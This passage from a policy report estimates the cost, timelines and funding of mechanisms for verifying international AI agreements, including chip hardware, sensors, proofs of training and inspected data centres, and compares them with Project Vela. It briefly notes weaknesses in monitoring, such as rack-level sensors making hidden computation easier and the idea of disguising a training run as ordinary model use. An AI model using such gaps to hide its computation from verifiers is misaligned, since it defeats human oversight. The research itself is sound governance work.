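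Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the building. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the computers in an inner room. The inspected side would control the outer room, watch the operators and search them as they left. It would block or monitor every signal, perhaps with a metal cage around the room. Both sides would therefore pay for guards and technical staff. RAND did not intend its figures to cover this arrangement.

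The proxy could also be too high. Recomputation checks only a small sample of the work, so the facility for it could be much smaller than an enterprise-scale site that serves customers all day. The $277–345 million figure is more relevant to a data centre in which every machine does ordinary work under verification. But that data centre might also train models, and RAND's design is for running models that are already trained.

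### How long monitoring and inspection would take

For monitoring and inspection, the literature gives many more timelines than cost estimates. Scher and Thiergart give the most detailed timelines. The table shows their estimates of how long it would take to design and implement some of the main methods.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical inspections | Mostly under 1 year |
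| Joint control of what enters and leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Power and network sensors | 1–3 years |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
| FlexHEG, including versions built into new chips | 2–5 years |
| Re-running samples of training | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years |

These times assume that governments around the world treat AI as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the numbers, which they describe as quick estimates. No government has yet made an effort of that kind, so the two years since they published the estimates in November 2024 don't count toward these times.

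Estimates for a trusted data centre vary widely because governments could rely either on intrusive restrictions on staff or on the hardware itself. The first approach could be ready fairly soon using existing chips, but staff would have to stay on site with severely limited contact with the outside world. The second might require new chips that both sides had examined, which could take years of joint work.

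Manufacturing would be the main delay for sensors. Scher and Thiergart expected mass production to take many months to a couple of years, but they assumed that the world had a few million advanced AI chips. By July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited a count of 20.2 million. The two figures may not cover exactly the same chips, but making enough sensors would clearly be a larger task now.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Five years may be a cautious estimate of how long the technology would take, because they assumed difficult conditions, for example that developers can split training across many small sites and that the rules also cover secret military work. But they don't say how many people or how much money the effort would need,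 so their timeline can't be used to estimate a budget.

Baker and colleagues give no overall timeline or price, but they explain what would drive the cost of monitoring from outside the chips. Accurate readings might require a sensor or network tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but would make it easier to hide computing work. They expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be relatively cheap.

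Physical inspection needs the least research, but inspectors have to be paid every year. There is no published estimate of this cost, so the figures here are illustrative. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, which would cost $1.25 million a year per site if each cost $250,000. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and one round-the-clock post at each would cost $625 million a year.

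At $1.25 million, permanent inspectors would cost about 1.5% of the $85 million a year that Epoch AI's model implies for a 10-megawatt site, and about 15% of the equivalent figure for a one-megawatt site. These percentages are rough because the model is for a much larger data centre, but permanent inspectors are clearly a poor fit for small sites.

Small sites are likely to matter more over time. Scher and Thiergart cite research in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. An agreement to prevent models above a fixed level of ability would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller data centres, and its inspection costs would rise even if nobody bought more chips.

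### Which mechanisms are still at the research stage

Many of Ansari's 20 mechanisms come in more than one version, with different ratings. For example, a software location check is near-term, but one built into tamper-resistant hardware still needs research. Sorting the mechanisms by version shows how many a government could buy soon.

| Readiness | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now or near-term | 9 | Cloud billing records, workload classification, identity checks on cloud customers, power monitoring, chip registries, physical inspection, cloud access controls, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment |
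| Weaker version deployable or near-term, stronger version at the research stage or earlier | 4 | Location checks, remote attestation, limits on networking, licences for computing |
| Research stage or earlier only | 7 | Counting operations on the chip, attestation through trusted execution environments, proofs of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, remote disablement, joint cryptographic control of training |

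Several of the nine most mature mechanisms are administrative. They work well when a government has authority over the company it is checking, and less well when it is checking a rival state. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of a system for verifying a treaty. Physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment are in the top row, and the other four (counting operations, proofs of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches) are in the bottom row.

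Ansari based the ratings on published work and did not consult a panel of experts or run new tests. Secret work by a chipmaker or an intelligence agency could have advanced some mechanisms beyond their ratings.

For mechanisms built into chips, Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop them. Installing the new chips in enough data centres would then take another four years. The total of five and a half to eight years overlaps with the six to ten years that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect for special-purpose verification chips.

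Extra money would probably speed up development more than deployment, which depends on how quickly data centres replace old chips. Adding devices to existing servers would avoid some of that wait, which is a good argument for retrofits even if they turn out to be less secure than a new chip.

Deployment may also have a deadline, because governments can require a new feature in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make them. Ansari thinks this leverage could weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one, as other countries build their own factories and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. If chip firms started work in January 2027, Aarne and colleagues' estimate would put widespread deployment between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, so even the fastest schedule would be slightly too late in Ansari's pessimistic case.

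### Installing devices across a fleet

Multiplying the number of servers by the cost per server gives a rough installation cost. The number of servers is easier to estimate than the cost per server. If all 20.2 million chips in the worldwide count were in eight-chip servers, as the H100s in Lucid's testbed are, there would be about 2.5 million servers.

The costs per server are assumed, because no supplier has published a price for a finished device. In the low case, each server gets simple power and network sensors, at $1,500 for parts and $500 for fitting and testing. In the high case, it gets a sealed enclosure and a secure processor, at $20,000 for parts and $5,000 for fitting and testing. The table applies both costs to three groups of chips.

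| Chips covered | Servers | Low case, $2,000 each | High case, $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre in the treaty example, 50,000 chips | 6,250 | $12.5 million | $156 million |
| Chips in large data centres already identified from public sources, about 3 million | 379,000 | $0.8 billion | $9.5 billion |
| All 20.2 million chips | 2.5 million | $5.1 billion | $63 billion |

These sums look manageable for a single data centre. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so on Epoch AI's figures it costs roughly $88,000 a year to own and run. The low case is about 2% of that and the high case about 28%. Spread over four years of use, they fall to about 0.6% and 7%.

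Taking a server out of service for a day to fit the device would cost only about $240. But if the device permanently slowed the server by 1%, the owner would lose about $3,500 worth of computing over four years, which is more than the whole low-case price.

Spending would also continue after installation. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to regularly open a random sample of the devices to check for tampering. If inspections, repairs and replacements cost 10% of the original price each year, they would add $0.5–6.3 billion annually across the whole fleet. This excludes research, certification and trusted data centres for recomputation.

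Inspectors would have to find the chips before fitting anything to them. The middle row of the table covers only 15% of the fleet because the underlying search concentrated on large facilities visible in permits, company documents and satellite images. The same research traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to specific buildings. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. No one has published an estimate of the cost of finding them all.

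The total depends heavily on where the devices go. Epoch AI's model assumes newer Nvidia systems with 72 chips in a rack. If the whole fleet used this layout, it would fill about 281,000 racks, and putting one $25,000 device on each would cost $7 billion instead of $63 billion. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues would need even fewer devices because it sits only at the edge of the data centre, but the inspector would see much less of what happened inside.

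Replacing all 20.2 million chips with new ones at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, nearly ten times as much as the high case of putting a $25,000 device in every server.

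## Funding set against cost, approach by approach

The fairest comparison is between research funding and the cost of a working prototype, since grants are not expected to pay for fitting devices to millions of servers. This is possible only for chip-based mechanisms. Funders have awarded about $5.8 million for them since 2024, roughly a fifth of the $30 million that two of FlexHEG's designers think a prototype needs. For every other approach, either the funding or the cost estimate is largely missing.

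| Approach | Dedicated money | Partial or enabling money | Cost to prototype | Cost to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip mechanisms | $5.8 million awarded, plus $2–10 million announced | $1.2 million awarded to Trustless TEE | About $30 million | $63 billion for all AI servers (illustrative) |
| Proofs of training | $32,000–96,000 awarded | $60,000 career grant; public cryptography funding, share unknown | No estimate in money; about 3 years | $2–10 million per $100 million training run |
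| Recomputation and monitoring | None listed separately | £0.6 million paid by ARIA to Amodo, purpose unstated | No estimate | $5.1 billion for all AI servers (illustrative) |
| Verifiable facilities | None found | A government-funded institute's support for Lucid's testbed, value unknown | $37–50 million for a similar facility | $277–345 million per large site |

One illustrative figure is based on $25,000 per server for a sealed enclosure and secure processor, and the other on $2,000 per server for simple power and network sensors. The facility costs are for data centres that protect AI models from theft, which would not let a rival state check anything.

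Most of the cost of proofs of training recurs with every run. Under a hypothetical treaty covering 20 runs a year at $100 million each, the proofs would cost $40–200 million a year, not counting the network taps that the Paris protocol also requires.

The monitoring row understates funding because Amodo's award is counted under chips, although Amodo's published measurements cover network traffic. Moving the whole award would leave $4.6 million for chips and give monitoring $1.2 million. Some of Longview's money may also have gone to power sensors.

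The gap between funding and cost is probably largest for facilities. All the dedicated awards in the table together would pay for only 12–16% of one small secure data centre.

The table omits the budgets of CAISI, AISI and ARIA's two programmes because nobody has published what share of them, if any, goes to verification.

### How the chip ratio changes with the counting rule

The simplest calculation adds the two dedicated funding calls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its donors to distribute $4.1 million in the 2024 FlexHEG round, and Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute $2–10 million. The total is $6.1–14.1 million, or 20–47% of the $30 million estimate.

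This range mixes awarded money with announced money, and other ways of counting give quite different answers.

| What counts | Sum | Share of $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG round only | $4.1 million | 14% |
| FlexHEG round and Longview's announced range | $6.1–14.1 million | 20–47% |
| The same, plus the fund's other verification grants | $7.8–15.8 million | 26–53% |
| All the fund's awards, without Longview | $5.8 million | 19% |
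| The fund's awards, without Longview or Amodo | $4.6 million | 15% |
| Money that funders have probably paid or may have paid | $0.2–1.2 million | 1–4% |

The upper figures depend heavily on how Longview spent its money. The single FlexHEG organisation it considered funding would be close to what the $30 million estimate is based on. If Longview instead spent the money on location checks and bandwidth limiters, hardly any of it would count towards a FlexHEG prototype, and the share would fall back towards 19%.

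The last row of the table is low mainly because funders seldom publish payments. The lower figure is Ulyssean's early grant of $170,000, which isn't part of the $5.8 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* mentions the institute's $1 million share of the FlexHEG round and gives the status of that year's grants as "Funds allocated", which could mean paid or only set aside. Two years after the round, the donors have probably paid most of the $4.1 million, but no public record confirms it.

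The funding is a much smaller share of deployment costs than of prototype costs. The $6.1–14.1 million would be 4–9% of the $156 million needed to put the more expensive device on every server in one data centre with 50,000 chips, and 0.01–0.02% of the cost for all the world's AI servers. Even a tenfold increase in grants would not pay for deployment. These percentages are a poor measure of whether philanthropists have given enough, however, since the owners of the data centres, or the governments that signed a treaty, would presumably pay for installation.

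### What 50 people would cost

Staff numbers are a rough check on whether these sums miss a lot of money. If the field has barely 50 technical specialists, as the Institute for Progress says, and each costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year with overheads, the total would be $7.5–12.5 million a year.

The dedicated awards for chips and proofs come to about $5.9 million over three years, or $2 million a year. That would pay for about a sixth to a quarter of the 50 people. Even if Longview awarded its full $10 million and the recipients spent all of it in those three years, total funding would reach only $5.3 million a year.

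So either other budgets, such as think tanks' general grants, pay for many of these people, or many of them work on verification only part-time, and probably both are true. The institute calls the count "optimistic", which suggests that it includes people only loosely connected to the field.

A narrower count of the workforce brings the estimated cost closer to the grants. The head of Amodo, who writes online as tomsmilton, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 full-time engineers do this work, on fewer than a dozen projects. Fewer than three of those projects have more than five full-time staff. Fifteen engineers would cost $2.3–3.8 million a year, only a little more than the dedicated awards.

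The same essay estimates that total spending so far on technical verification for international agreements is under £15 million, and perhaps only £5–10 million ($6.7–13.3 million at $1.33 to the pound). The awards in the table plus Longview's announced range total $7.9–15.9 million, which largely overlaps with the essay's lower estimate.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Amodo's estimate may rest partly on the same public grant lists. Amodo also wants Britain to fund verification, so it has an interest in showing how little anyone has spent, and it admits in its essay to "talking our own book". Still, Amodo runs one of the dozen projects and is well placed to know about the others. A large undiscovered programme would probably have shown up in the number of engineers, though a secret government one might not have.

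### What Project Vela cost

People who want more money for AI verification often compare it with Project Vela, ARPA's programme to detect nuclear tests. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, reports that spending on the part of the programme that dealt with underground explosions grew from $10 million in its first fiscal year to an annual rate of about $66 million by the next, which made it the largest earth-science project in the United States.

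Adjusted with the US consumer price index, those sums are about $106 million and $700 million in 2024 dollars. The second is roughly 350 times the $2 million a year awarded specifically for AI verification.

The early peak of $66 million a year may not be typical. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, enough for only about three years at that rate. The underground programme also paid for test explosions, so much of the $66 million may not have counted as seismology. In 2024 dollars, the $202 million is about $1.7–2.2 billion, depending on when ARPA spent it, or very roughly $200 million a year.

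For later years, the council gives ARPA's annual budgets, in millions of dollars, for seismic research and for developing seismometer arrays.

| Year | At the time | 2024 dollars | Year | At the time | 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | 251 | 1979 | 8 | 35 |
| 1971 | 20 | 155 | 1980 | 11 | 42 |
| 1972 | 19 | 143 | 1981 | 15 | 52 |
| 1973 | 12 | 85 | 1982 | 18 | 59 |
| 1974 | 10 | 64 | 1983 | 18 | 57 |
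| 1975 | 9 | 52 | 1984 | 14 | 42 |
| 1976 | 12 | 66 | 1985 | 14 | 41 |
| 1977 | 11 | 57 | 1986 | 15 | 43 |
| 1978 | 9 | 43 | 1987 | 16 | 44 |

ARPA's seismic budgets for the 18 years total $262 million, or about $1.3 billion in 2024 dollars. The smallest, in 1979, was worth $35 million in 2024 dollars, more than the whole three-year cost estimate for a FlexHEG prototype. These budgets exclude the satellites and the Air Force's costs for running its detection system.

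ARPA paid for large arrays of seismometers and a worldwide network of standard seismographs, which helped make seismology a well-equipped science. It also paid for new instruments, prototype detection stations and experimental explosions, some of them nuclear, to learn what a hidden test would look like.

According to the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*, work on the satellites began with a meeting on 15 December 1960, while diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The first pair reached orbit six days after the 1963 treaty took effect, according to *VELA*, a history of the programme. Twelve satellites monitored the treaty for 21 years and recorded about 40 events.

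### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that Vela served a negotiation already under way. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958, and the US president announced the programme's expansion in May 1960 specifically to support the talks. No comparable negotiation on AI is under way, so engineers cannot know which rule their devices will have to check.

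Vela was also useful without a treaty, because its stated aim was to improve the country's ability to detect and analyse foreign nuclear explosions, which the armed forces wanted to do anyway. Under the labels used for AI funding, much of Vela's money would count as partial. The closest equivalent from the Institute for Progress is a proposal for American intelligence agencies to find large foreign data centres and work out what they are doing, using methods such as satellite images, infrared sensing and chip sales records. This work could also attract a large budget because it would be useful without a treaty, but that budget would not pay for devices that a rival state would accept in its own data centres.

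Most of the tools for checking AI training have to sit inside the other side's buildings, with that side's permission, because training, unlike a nuclear explosion, gives off no signal that instruments can detect from another continent or from orbit. On-site work got little money even in nuclear monitoring. Of the Energy Department's $69.6 million budget for test-ban research in 1997, $45.1 million was for satellites and only $0.2 million for on-site inspection.

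Daley thinks the comparison with arms control is useful for questions of method but not of strategy. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have much less reason to accept limits.

For these reasons, Vela's budget is not a target for AI verification. A prototype enclosure or network tap costs far less than a satellite. Vela is more useful as evidence that a government can increase this kind of research very quickly once it decides it wants a treaty.

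### The case for small sums now

Amodo, Lucid Computing and the Institute for Progress all argue that modest spending now would give governments choices later. Amodo and Lucid call their goal "radical optionality", meaning several tested designs for different rules instead of one plan. Their argument assumes only that a treaty might happen and that there would then be no time to start from nothing.

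The institute adds that without better technology, states could check only crude agreements, which might rely on mass inspections or on shutting down data centres altogether. An agreement to slow one dangerous kind of research could then end up halting nearly everything. On this view, verification research is worth funding even if one dislikes the idea of a pause, because it makes narrower agreements possible.

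A $30 million prototype programme would cost about 0.05% of the illustrative $63 billion for fitting devices to all AI servers. The programme would pay for itself if it made installation 0.05% cheaper, assuming installation was certain to happen, or about 5% cheaper if there were only a 1% chance of it happening. A 5% saving seems achievable, given how early the designs are.

Amodo's traffic tests are useful for anyone designing a monitoring system, but no complete FlexHEG has appeared in public so far. Small sums have paid for knowledge about the parts, which would shorten a later programme, but not for anything a negotiator could offer to install. The whole round was only 14% of the designers' own estimate, so these results are little guide to what the full $30 million would achieve.

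This kind of option also loses value over time. A device designed for today's servers may not fit the racks that data centres buy in 2030, and network links keep getting faster. Someone would have to keep paying to update the designs until governments wanted them. Vela's seismic budget fell by almost three quarters in nominal terms between 1970 and 1979 but never reached zero, so the experts and their equipment stayed in place.

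### Could the field use more money?

The opposing view is that money is not the main limit. Extra grants would achieve little if there were too few specialists to hire, if chipmakers refused to help, or if no government wanted an agreement. The evidence for these three separate obstacles varies a lot.

The shortage of specialists is probably temporary. The FlexHEG programme could afford about 40 engineers, nearly three times the 15 who now work on verification full time, so it would have to hire from other fields. That should be possible, because the work needs chip designers, network engineers and security experts, many of whom already work in industry. Amodo's head points to the chip designers around Cambridge and to Britain's national cybersecurity centre.

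Neighbouring fields have also put new money to use quickly. AISI built a technical staff of more than 100 in under three years. It also named the first 60 recipients of its Alignment Project within about a year of its launch, and raised the project's total funding to £27 million. Alignment already had many more researchers than verification does, so a verification call of that size might not attract 60 good projects. A call offering a quarter of that amount would be a more realistic test.

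The small FlexHEG round slightly exceeded its budget, which suggests that the recommenders found enough projects they liked, but it doesn't show that they would have found enough for a $30 million round. Longview's results would be better evidence of how much money the field could use. If Longview received good applications for the full $10 million, the field could clearly have used more money in 2025, but if it awarded only $2 million, the reason might have been a lack of good applicants.

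The timing of funding matters too. In the 1990s an American programme for university research on test-ban monitoring had budget problems every year, and the National Research Council found that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. AI verification has a similar problem. Most recipients in the FlexHEG round have not received a second award from the same fund, and an experienced engineer may hesitate to leave a secure job for a one-year grant. A commitment of $2 million a year for five years might attract better people than $10 million given all at once.

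Some approaches depend more than others on chipmakers' cooperation. Baker and colleagues list developing secure designs and getting them adopted in leading AI chips as separate tasks, and a grant to an outside laboratory can't make a chipmaker adopt them. The strongest kind of network tap may also need changes to the hardware next to the chip. But power sensors, simpler taps and trusted computers for recomputation can all work with existing chips, so funding could advance them considerably without a chipmaker's permission.

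A funder could buy a rack of AI servers for a team that can't afford one, but money would help much less with getting the secret keys and firmware that a team may need to change how a commercial chip behaves.

Baker and colleagues also say that all the technical approaches need pilot programmes and red teams, as well as funding. A funder can pay a red team to test a device, but a pilot needs a working data centre, which only a company or a government can provide.

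The lack of a committed government is the hardest obstacle to remove with money. Daley writes that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". In 1963, Moscow and Washington each proposed a number of inspections based on a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, not on a seismologist's calculation. Better instruments could have reduced the uncertainty, but each government would still have had to decide how much to tolerate, and opponents at home can always demand a little more certainty.

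Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes a technical conference in the late 1950s at which Soviet and American scientists split along national lines over what the equipment could detect and how to interpret the data. American money alone is therefore unlikely to persuade Chinese officials that a device works. Joint experiments would help more, but both governments would have to agree to them.

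By the early 1970s, many of the people involved in Vela thought that the technical work was largely done and that a full test ban had become a political question. ARPA's research on underground tests had given governments a way to verify such a ban, but they did not sign one until 1996. The Vela satellites, by contrast, were used almost immediately because the 1963 treaty already banned the tests they could detect.

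The letter from company staff in July and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact suggest some demand for AI verification, but neither commits a government to anything. Fortune (2026) described American AI policy at the time of the letter as chaotic and rapidly shifting. Daley considers a more modest agreement plausible, in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs and let each other monitor them, without capping what either could build. Each side would get some warning of the other's progress, but a country that expected to turn a lead into a lasting advantage would have little reason to give one.

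Governments could show interest in verification at very little cost. Amodo's head suggests that AISI start by reviewing the recomputation pilot in Sheffield, and perhaps try to disguise a training run as ordinary use of a finished model. AISI could do that with its own staff and without awarding a grant.
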